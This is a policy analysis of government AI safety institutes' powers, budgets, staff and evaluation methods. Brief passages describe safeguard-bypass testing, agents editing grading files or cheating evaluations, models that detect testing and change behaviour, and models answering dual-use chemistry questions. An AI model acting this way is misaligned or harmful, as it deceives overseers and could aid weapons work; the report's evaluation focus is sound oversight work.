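# Can small government AI safety bodies do useful evaluation work beside the resources of frontier AI companies?

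## Government AI evaluators and what counts as useful work

An AI safety institute is a public research body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, for dangers to the public and to national security. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, at an AI safety summit hosted by the British government. A year later, an international network of such bodies had ten members. Most are small. The American one has $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), while the companies whose models it tests plan to spend hundreds of billions on computing.

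Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 because models were improving quickly and few officials could examine them, so they had to rely on what the companies training frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told them. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, bases its case for the institutes on their in-house expertise and lack of a financial stake in the results. The US effort grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which came amid worry about jobs, stolen intellectual property, misinformation and national security, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The institutes also do research and write guidance. CSIS thought it unusual for one government body to combine this work with testing, and attributed the combination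 to the speed of the field and the number of open questions.

### Which bodies can only ask

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to the nonprofit SSTI, adjusted its priorities. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an order issued on 29 September. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that the order tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

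On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tasks the centre with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.) The centre also assesses adversary countries' models and is charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same office therefore examines American models and advocates for their makers abroad, which gives outsiders some reason to discount its reassuring results, even if every measurement is sound.

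Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation at the heart of government that tests leading AI systems before and after release. In mid-2026 its listed research still included cyber attacks, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how people might keep control of them if they do not, so its work had narrowed less than one might expect from the new name.

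Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. The UK institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the missing power among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed that a separate regulator, rather than the institute, have powers to delay or prohibit a release, while the institute supplies technical evidence. For now the government still relies on requests, as on 1 December 2026, when the prime minister's office asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need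 to draw a line in the sand*).

The American position is similar, and neither body has its own statute. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the US centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The accord that six technology companies made with the White House in September gives the centre no new powers. Under the accord's latest milestones, set out in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until the end of December to hire an external auditor, which it chooses and pays itself.

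In 2024, legal power and technical skill belonged to different bodies. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank comparison from that year, found that the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, was the only one of the early institutes with regulatory powers. CFG also judged that it was not really a safety institute, because more than a hundred days after its launch it had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist. The British and American bodies had filled those posts or equivalent ones within about eighty days.

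Singapore built its institute more cheaply, out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded in 2022. CFG described the institute's work as testing, safer model design and ways to show where AI-generated content comes from, under a government that also wants businesses to adopt AI. By 2024 the institute had helped attack a frontier model to find its weaknesses, but it had no power to require anything of developers. Japan set up an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, mainly to work out how to design evaluations. South Korea announced its own at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Canada had published plans by that autumn. Australia joined the international network the same year, before saying much about what its body would do.

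### How an evaluation works

DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, shows the order of the work and how much of it a government can leave to others. It came from a partnership between the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. The details below are from FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

An evaluation starts with choosing a risk and building tasks that stand in for it. Here the government chose chemistry, and experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist or someone making a weapon might ask them. Scale kept the set private because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory.

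The evaluator then has to obtain the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model without permission, and the US centre has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. For most leading American models, the evaluator needs the developer's agreement, especially to test them before release.

Running the model takes a good deal of judgement. The evaluator decides how to phrase the prompts, which tools to supply and how much text the model may produce in one attempt. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and when it is done poorly, the resulting low score reflects the tester's effort as much as the model's ability. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one attempt per task is rarely enough. Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models.

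Scoring can be as simple as comparing answers with a key. It is harder for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, because an agent may reach the result being scored in a way the test's designers didn't intend. This is common enough that the US centre's research blog has a post on cheating in agent evaluations.

The models in DualChem were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. If the 600 questions are treated as a random sample of all the questions that might have been asked, the standard error for the best model is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 63% to 71%. A two-point gap between models may then be noise. NIST argues in its guidance document AI 800-3 that evaluations are more valid when evaluators state such a statistical model explicitly. But officials cannot determine from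 these calculations whether the model makes a novice more dangerous. For that they need a human baseline, which measures how people do on the same tasks, ideally novices with the model and novices without it.

Finally, the evaluator reports its findings, whether to the developer, other agencies, or the public. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that a company could keep building such tests in any field officials cared about, but that the government had to remain responsible for the analysis and policy decisions.

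The version of the model an evaluator needs also depends on what the test measures. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how far it gets in breaking into a cyber range (a simulated computer network). The evaluator wants the model's safeguards switched off for this, because otherwise a refusal would look the same as an inability. Developers frequently supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A safeguard test requires the version customers will use, and the tester tries to get past its safeguards, for example by disguising a request for a nerve agent as a question about pesticides. A test of the model's own conduct involves no harmful request. The evaluator might give an agent a programming job, leave the file that grades the work within its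 reach, and see whether the agent edits that file.

DualChem tests both capability and safeguards. Its accuracy scores measure models' knowledge, but its findings on safeguards are more troubling. Models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and they were no less willing to answer as the risk rose and the benefit shrank.

### Three tests of usefulness

Evaluation work is most useful when it shows something that the developer did not know or would not publish. A public evaluator that repeats the company's own tests and gets the same numbers adds a little value by confirming them, but finding a flaw that the company missed is worth more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, though their source is a government department's annual report, and confirmation from the developers would carry more weight. Developers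 apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, as the Commons committee heard, so even a simple comparison of several companies' models by one method can also give the public information that no single company has much reason to publish.

How reliable an evaluation needs to be depends on the action it will inform. To repair a safeguard, a developer's engineers need one reproducible way to defeat it. A minister who wants to hold back a product, or tell the country it is safe, needs to know how hard the evaluators tried, how large the margin of error is and whether the test tasks resemble the real danger.

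A useful finding reaches someone who can act on it in time, such as an engineer at the company, an official buying software, a minister or the defender of a hospital's network. DualChem appeared twenty months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership. That delay is tolerable for a reusable set of questions but would make a verdict on one model useless. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. Experts from other agencies may take part in its evaluations, so unpublished findings can still reach others in government, but nobody outside can then check them.

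Government evaluators don't need to match a developer's total resources, because developers spend most of their money on training models and serving them to customers, which testers don't have to do. CSIS compared the AI safety institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The agency can test cars without being able to manufacture them. But the comparison overstates the institutes' authority, since the highway agency also sets national safety standards, as ABC News noted, whereas AI developers submit to testing by choice.

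A serious objection is that a public body will fail all three tests if the gap in resources is large enough. A developer with thousands of times the money will already have run any experiment that the public body can afford, so the public body finds nothing new. It cannot pay for strong elicitation or long runs, so its low scores are falsely reassuring. Its few staff cannot keep up with frequent releases, so it reports on a model that customers are already using or that the developer has replaced.

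A deeper objection concerns ability rather than money. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that "Oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee," and argues that this assumption weakens as AI systems outgrow the people who check them. Recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and he argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve this problem. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute, and finds more strain where the capability gap is wider. He acknowledges that the ratings are his alone and that six cases cannot separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions. The gap he describes is between an AI system and whoever oversees it, so even a developer with an enormous budget faces it. It is therefore a reason to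 doubt all testing of this kind rather than small public testers in particular.

The objection about resources is harder to answer, but it affects some findings more than others. If a small team breaks a safeguard and others can repeat the method, the safeguard is broken, whatever the team's budget. The resource gap matters most when a government wants to say that a model is safe, because a small team's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that an attacker who could spend a hundred times as much would also fail.

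## Public budgets beside developers' spending

Governments publish roughly what they give their AI evaluators, though the totals often mix a yearly allocation with a one-off grant, or funding for testing with funding for research, training and regulation. The leading technology companies announce how much they plan to spend on computing, but the amount developers spend on testing their own models is not available. Without it, the usual comparison between a few million dollars of public funding and several hundred billion of planned computing spending is a poor guide to whether a public evaluator can do its job.

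### Three years at $10 million

Congress first funded the US centre in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. According to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the centre but cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12% that year. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million but didn't get it.

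The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. After inflation, that is a small cut. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the congressional text, which reserves "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement and, within that, "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. NIST therefore has to spend at least $55 million on AI, but it does not have to give the centre the full $10 million.

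In practice, NIST seems to have given the centre slightly more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the centre's existing base as $11 million. The extra million may come from the rest of NIST's AI money, for which Congress set a minimum but no maximum.

The centre is small even by NIST's standards. In fiscal 2026 NIST had $51.2 million for research on fire and resilience, about five times the centre's allocation. Congress evidently could have given the centre more, since it also put $663 million, about 66 times the centre's allocation, through NIST's accounts that year for projects that individual members had requested.

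NIST has also been slow to spend some of its AI money. In fiscal 2025 it committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI. It then expected to commit $70 million in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably including uncommitted money from the year before. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the centre may well have used its whole share. Even so, a larger appropriation might not lead to more testing within the same year.

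The Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the $16 million increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations, which the centre has since stopped doing. This is the only programme increase in NIST's submission. The request would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, and would shrink NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, largely by ending the members' projects.

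*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST directors, gives a slightly different figure for the requested total, $28 million. The two figures seem to use different starting points. NIST's whole AI budget line would rise to $73 million, which is $17 million above the $56 million that Congress enacted for 2026 but $16 million above NIST's inflation-adjusted version of that sum.

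Congress had not agreed to any of this by late November. In April, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the software company Workday wrote to House appropriators asking for more funding for the centre. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Proposals in the House range from $20 million to $100 million a year. The House's draft budget has $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, close to the $729 million requested, but that total does not show how much the centre would get.

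The government was funded by a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so the centre probably began its fourth year with about the same $10 million.

### The modernisation money

The centre has had one other source of money, the Technology Modernization Fund. It is an unusual source for this work because it pays to upgrade old computer systems at federal agencies. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the fund, announced $10 million for the institute's growth. GSA reasoned that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that testing them in one central place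 would save the government billions of dollars.

Accounts differ on whether the centre has to pay the money back. The GSA called it an investment, and Stevens called it a "one-time grant". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, calls it a loan and adds that the centre is spreading it over two years.

The fund's rules suggest that at least half of the award was a loan. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, in February 2024, five months before it announced the institute's award, the GSA began requiring agencies to repay at least 50% of new investments. It moved towards full repayment in May 2025. If the earlier rule applied without exception, the centre or its parent would owe at least $5 million, or half of one year's appropriation. A body that has to repay an award from a flat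 budget gains some time to build tools and test models, but much less lasting capacity than the size of the award implies.

It is also unclear which year the money belongs to. NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million from the GSA in fiscal 2025 "for IT modernization". That is close to half of the $10 million and could be the first instalment, although the accounts do not link it to the centre. They list no such transfer for fiscal 2026, when Transformer puts the centre's funds at about $15 million. The centre may have received money in one year and spent it in the next, which would reconcile the accounts with Transformer's figure.

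### Why Britain has six times the budget, or eight

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the UK institute. It allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year starting in April 2025 and £60 million a year for the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). The department describes all such figures in its plan as a guide, since it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend.

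A four-year plan gives the institute an advantage over an American body whose appropriation Congress has to renew each year. The institute can promise a researcher a job or start a two-year study with a fair idea of what it can afford. But the plan begins with a 9% cut, even though the department says the money is meant to maintain current operations. After that the budget stays flat in cash terms, and with inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million of 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Over the same period the department plans to raise the budget of ARIA, its agency for speculative research, from £220 million to £400 million.

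Some descriptions of the institute also cite an older figure of £100 million. CFG used this figure in 2024 for the initial investment, alongside a commitment to maintain yearly funding until 2030, so it is not an annual budget.

News reports disagree about how much more funding the institute has than the American centre. Transformer says it has "almost six times" as much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published four months later, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counts the modernisation money and Associated Press leaves it out.

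The loan doesn't fully explain the gap. Neither report gives the British sum it used, but the sums can be guessed using an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million. The later allocation of £60 million is about $80 million, which is 8 times $10 million. So the two reports probably used different British years as well. With £60 million as the British figure and the loan included in the American one, the ratio would be 5.3.

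A ratio of eight better describes the gap in regular funding, because the American centre may have to repay the extra money and cannot count on getting more. A ratio slightly above five is more accurate for what each body could spend in 2026.

### Singapore and the other institutes

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's budget is often reported as S$10 million a year, which appears to be the yearly average of a five-year grant. The institute says its host, the Digital Trust Centre, is funded by a S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, starting on 1 October 2022. Mokhtar's *Singapore to invest $50 mil over next five years* reported the plan in The Edge Singapore when a minister announced it.

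The announcement described a grant for "digital trust" in general, including privacy technology and decentralised identity systems as well as testing and assurance. The host centre's tasks include research at universities, joint projects with companies, giving businesses a place to experiment with sharing data, and training 100 specialists. So only part of the S$10 million a year can be paying for AI evaluation, and the published total does not show how much. If the five years run from the starting date, the grant ends in September 2027.

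Most other figures need similar care. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years. The EU AI Office began with €46.5 million, which the European Commission moved from existing budgets without specifying how long it should last. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, assumed five years to calculate an annual figure in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). The result is still a bad measure of European spending on testing, because the office also enforces the AI Act.

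| Body | Published sum | Per year | What the money covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, appropriation | Up to US$10 million, fiscal 2026 | US$10 million | Research, standards and testing | FedScoop; Federal Budget IQ |
| US centre, modernisation fund | US$10 million over two years | About US$5 million | Growth of the institute; probably repayable in part | GSA; Transformer |
| UK institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | As published | The whole institute, without a split between testing and other work | DSIT |
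| Singapore | S$50 million from October 2022 | S$10 million on average | Host centre's research, industry projects and training, mixed with testing | Singapore AI Safety Institute; Mokhtar |
| Canada | C$50 million, 2024 to 2029 | C$10 million on average | The whole institute, without a split | CFG |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start | €9.3 million if spread over five years | Regulation mixed with evaluation | CFG; Center for AI Policy |
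| Japan | None announced by September 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Center for AI Policy |
| South Korea | No figure in the 2024 comparison | Unknown | Institute still at the planning stage in 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| Australia | No figure in the 2024 comparison | Unknown | Institute still at the planning stage in 2024 | Center for AI Policy |

The Center for AI Policy used figures like these to argue that the United States had committed the least money of any country with a published budget. That is true of the totals but not of the yearly amounts, as the group partly conceded when it called the annual American sum "middling at best". Canada and Singapore each budget roughly US$7 million a year, and the EU AI Office about US$10 million on the five-year assumption. Britain's yearly budget is the exception, and the American one is typical of the rest.

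But the group's other argument still holds. The United States has far more private investment in AI than any other country with such an institute, so an ordinary budget there has to cover much more. Singapore can choose a few problems that suit it, such as how models behave in Asian languages, and leave the rest to others. The American centre has to examine models from the world's leading developers, which are based in the United States, as well as Chinese models. If it divided $10 million equally among five American developers and the Chinese models, each share would be less than $2 million.

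### Seven minutes of capital expenditure

The best-known measure of the companies' spending is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results. The $725 billion total was 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised their plans, so $725 billion is now a low estimate.

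The four companies' capital spending of $725 billion a year is 72,500 times the US centre's annual appropriation. At about $1.38 million a minute, they spend the equivalent of that appropriation in just over seven minutes. They spend the equivalent of the $27 million that the administration has requested for the centre in about 20 minutes, and of the UK institute's £60 million in about 58 minutes.

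These figures compare quite different things. The four companies do not include the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic, although the $725 billion covers some of these developers' spending indirectly, because they rent computing from companies on the list. Adding OpenAI's or Anthropic's computing bills to the total would therefore count some of the same machines twice. The total also includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers, such as a retailer that keeps its stock records on Amazon's servers.

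The centre's $10 million pays for one year's work, whereas a data centre bought in 2026 will still be running years later. If the equipment lasts five years on average, a fairer yearly cost for the 2026 purchases is $145 billion, and the time it takes to spend $10 million rises from seven minutes to 36. Five years is on the long side for chips and short for buildings, but no reasonable lifespan would bring the two amounts close.

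The larger problem with comparing budgets is that developers use most of their machines to train models or serve customers, and an evaluator has to do neither. If a developer doubles its spending on data centres to serve twice as many customers with the same model, the ratio of that spending to an evaluator's budget doubles, but the model is no harder to test.

The comparison over time is more useful. Between 2025 and 2026 the four companies planned to raise capital spending by more than three-quarters, while the American appropriation stayed level and the British allocation fell. The companies will use some of the new equipment to train more capable models, or to train models more often, and each new model gives evaluators more to do. Capital spending is a rough indicator of that extra work, since nobody knows how much of it goes to training and how much to serving customers. Still, evaluators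 on a flat budget have to become more efficient every year to keep up.

### What developers spend on evaluation

The fair comparison is with the money that developers spend on evaluating their own models. No developer appears to publish it.

Comparing these budgets is difficult partly because it is unclear which of a developer's costs to count as safety evaluation. Engineers test a model throughout its training, and much of that testing is meant to improve the product. The results of a single coding test may be used both to market the model and to assess whether it could help a hacker. The company's safety staff run their own tests on the same computers, and the company may also pay outside firms to look for flaws. The same developer could report very different sums depending on which of these costs it included, and a company that wanted to look responsible would have good reason to include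 more of them.

The narrow definition makes more sense for a comparison with public bodies. It would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to break safeguards and checks on the model's own conduct, along with the staff and computing they require. It would exclude routine measurements of whether a model has become better at writing or arithmetic.

In its budget request, NIST plans to spend $16 million on the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, or about $640,000 per person including contracts, equipment and other costs. As a rough comparison, suppose a developer has 100 people doing evaluation in the narrow sense, at the same cost per person. It would spend $64 million a year, about six times the US centre's appropriation and somewhat less than the UK institute's budget. If higher pay and heavier use of computing doubled the cost per person, the total would be $128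 million, or about 13 times the US appropriation.

The figure of 100 people is hypothetical, and a real developer could have far fewer or far more. But the true ratio would reach 72,500 only if a developer spent the whole $725 billion on evaluation. A gap of perhaps five or fifty times is much more believable, and with a gap of that size a well-chosen public project could still find something the company has missed. On these assumptions, the UK institute might even have more to spend than one developer's evaluation team, although it has to split its work among several developers.

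This makes the resource objection weaker than it appears from the headline figures, particularly for Britain, but a developer's total wealth still matters when the developer decides that a question is urgent. One-thousandth of the four companies' planned capital spending is $725 million, around six times the combined yearly budgets of the bodies in the table with published figures. A company of that size could multiply its evaluation spending within weeks of finding a worrying result, while the US centre would have to wait for Congress and the UK institute's budget is already planned to 2030.

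## Staff, pay and turnover

Money helps a public evaluator only if it can hire people who know how to test frontier models, and few people do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes had "only a few hundred full-time employees" doing independent safety evaluation of these models. Governments, private evaluators and developers all recruit from this small group, and developers pay much more.

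### Counting the evaluators

The estimate is based on public information about four organisations. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues gave no headcount for the US centre and noted only that it had far fewer resources than the UK institute.

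The three headcounts total between 136 and 170. Even with the US centre and smaller groups such as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, the total is probably in the low hundreds. The number who test models may be lower still, because the British figure covers all technical staff, including some who work on making models safer and do little testing.

DSIT (2026) confirmed the figure of over 100 in its July annual report. That summer, Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If Transformer was comparing technical staff, and the UK institute had only slightly more than 100, the centre had about 30. If it also counted the UK institute's policy and operations teams, the centre's total could be larger. NIST has asked Congress to fund 25 full-time staff, which would nearly double the centre's size if it has about 30 now.

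The lower figure also means that the UK institute employs at least half of the staff at the four organisations. A hiring freeze there would therefore reduce independent testing everywhere, including in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

The EU AI Office has fewer people for evaluation work than its total staff suggests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, puts that total at 125 in late 2025, against a goal of 140. The staff include lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and they are spread across six units, including one called "AI for Societal Good". Another of the six, the AI safety unit, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models wanted that unit alone to have 100 staff, about as many as the UK institute's technical team.

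### What the jobs pay

*Regulating AI Agents* also compares pay for senior technical roles. The last two columns below are calculated from its ranges.

| Employer | Pay for senior technical roles | Midpoint | Share of companies' midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | $80,500 | 24% |
| UK institute | $126,000 to $175,000 | $150,500 | 45% |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | $270,000 | 81% |
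| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 | $331,500 | 100% |

The bottom of the companies' pay range is 38% above the top of the UK institute's. The bottom of METR's range is also above the top of the institute's, so a researcher who wants to do independent testing can earn more outside government without working for a developer. The gap between the companies and the institute is wider if the companies' range excludes shares, and the companies probably pay more at their Californian headquarters than in Europe.

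Matching the companies' pay would cost less than one might expect, at least in Britain. Raising 100 people from the UK institute's midpoint to the companies' would cost $18.1 million a year, or about £13.6 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is about 21% of the institute's £66 million for 2025/26, and an overestimate if some of the 100 are junior. The same rise for 30 people at the US centre would cost $5.4 million, more than half of its appropriation. In Britain, the harder obstacle may be fairness within government, since a department that paid its AI researchers more than $300,000 would have to explain this to its other staff.

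Some countries avoid government pay scales by giving public work to a body outside the civil service. Brundage and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that supervises financial auditors under public authority and can pay more than the government does. They want a similar body to supervise private auditors of AI developers, but the argument about pay applies equally to a public evaluator. The US centre and the UK institute are both inside government departments, so their organisational form alone does not give them this freedom.

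### Why people come anyway

The UK's AI Security Institute offers candidates things that a developer cannot. It advertises access to leading models before their release and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its staff can compare unreleased models from several developers, whereas a developer's employees normally see only their own company's. The institute can offer this access only as long as developers keep agreeing to share their models.

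Senior staff who have already moved to the institute probably help it recruit others. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. DSIT also brings in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme and has set up a separate team to find AI specialists for government.

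The American approach relies more on short stays. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House hearing in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work. Someone who would refuse a permanent pay cut may accept one for two years, and will bring recent knowledge of how developers build and test their models.

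But a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend one. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move between industry and audit roles. Such a rule would protect a public evaluator's independence, but it would make a temporary stint there much less attractive, since the tester would have to spend months out of the best-paid jobs before going back. A compromise would be to bar testers only from their former employer's models, although that is hard to arrange in a team of 30 when there are only a handful of leading developers.

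Higher pay would not solve every problem. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes the EU AI Office's vacancies partly to slow procedures and to pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff, which delayed even the appointment of leaders. A researcher who already has a company offer is unlikely to wait that long. National authorities in the EU are also hiring for the same work, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the German authority alone.

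Transformer suggested that a law establishing the US centre might help it attract more talent by making jobs there more secure, since the next administration could not abolish it so easily. The decision to stop publishing the centre's assessments probably hurts recruitment too, because researchers build their reputations on published work.

Competition for evaluators is also growing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic has since partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation business, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Private evaluators may eventually add to what governments can do, but for now they need many of the same people that governments need.

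### What a small team loses

When a specialist leaves, the body may lose much of what it needs to repeat that person's tests. Brundage and colleagues note that many evaluations rely on private prompts, specialised human expertise or technical settings that nobody has fully documented. If a successor reruns a biology test on a new model and gets a lower score, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is weaker or the elicitation was poorer, and so can't tell whether the risk is rising.

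When a tester leaves, their relationships are harder to hand over than their files. A developer's engineers may trust a tester with details of an unreleased model because they have worked together before, and a replacement has to earn that trust from the start. Shared software makes turnover less damaging. The UK institute publishes Inspect, its tool for running evaluations, so a newcomer may already know how to use it, and the tests built on it remain after the people who wrote them leave.

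A body is much less likely to lose all its expertise in a field if it has more than one specialist there. Suppose a body covers five fields, such as biology, chemistry, cyber attacks, safeguards and models' own conduct, and each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving each year. With one specialist per field, the chance of losing all expertise in at least one field in a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With two per field it falls to 1 − (1 − 0.2²)⁵, or about 18%, and with three to about 4%.

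This calculation is illustrative, and it assumes that nobody is replaced within the year and that people decide to leave independently of one another. It overstates the risk from a planned tour of duty, because the successor can start before the specialist leaves, and understates the risk from a political dispute or a change of leadership, which can give several colleagues the same reason to leave at once.

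### Three directors in four months

The US centre had three leaders between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded Burns's resignation once the White House realised he had worked for the company. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

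His removal after four days also affects future hiring. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, so a government that rules out candidates because of a quarrel with their former employer shrinks an already tiny pool. People still at that company who are considering a pay cut to join the centre now have reason to fear being removed just as quickly.

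The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had long managed government research but had less obvious experience of testing AI models. In June he was the centre's main contact in discussions with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to two models on which the department had imposed export controls. He left the following month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and Financial Express wrote that the department gave no reason.

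Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director. He still held both jobs in early November, when ABC News reported that the centre had also "experienced departures", without saying who or how many had left. More staff may leave, as in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were to report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The administration has since replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

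An evaluator can work well without a permanent director. The UK institute appointed Adam Beaumont as interim director in September 2025, and he was still described as interim the following summer. But he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the institute's other senior scientists gave it some continuity. Raman, by contrast, also has an entire measurement agency to run, and the plan announced in October would take away some of the people best placed to run the centre for him.

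### How many people are enough

Transformer reported in July that the centre, though small, was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. This reputation is the main evidence for the claim that a few excellent people are enough, but it is weak. It reflects what others expect from the team rather than what the team has found, and Washington has few other teams for comparison.

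The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research are better proof that a small team can do valuable work. Both have become leading evaluators with a few dozen staff or fewer. They did this by specialising, METR in agents and Apollo in deception. The US centre has less freedom to specialise because its remit covers several kinds of risk, and an expert at finding deception in models may know nothing about viruses.

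*Regulating AI Agents* argues that if METR needs 30 people to evaluate one kind of risk, the EU AI Office will struggle to cover every kind. But 30 is the number of people METR has, and the work may require more or fewer. Some of METR's staff also develop new methods that other evaluators can use, so a second organisation could cover the same risk with a smaller team.

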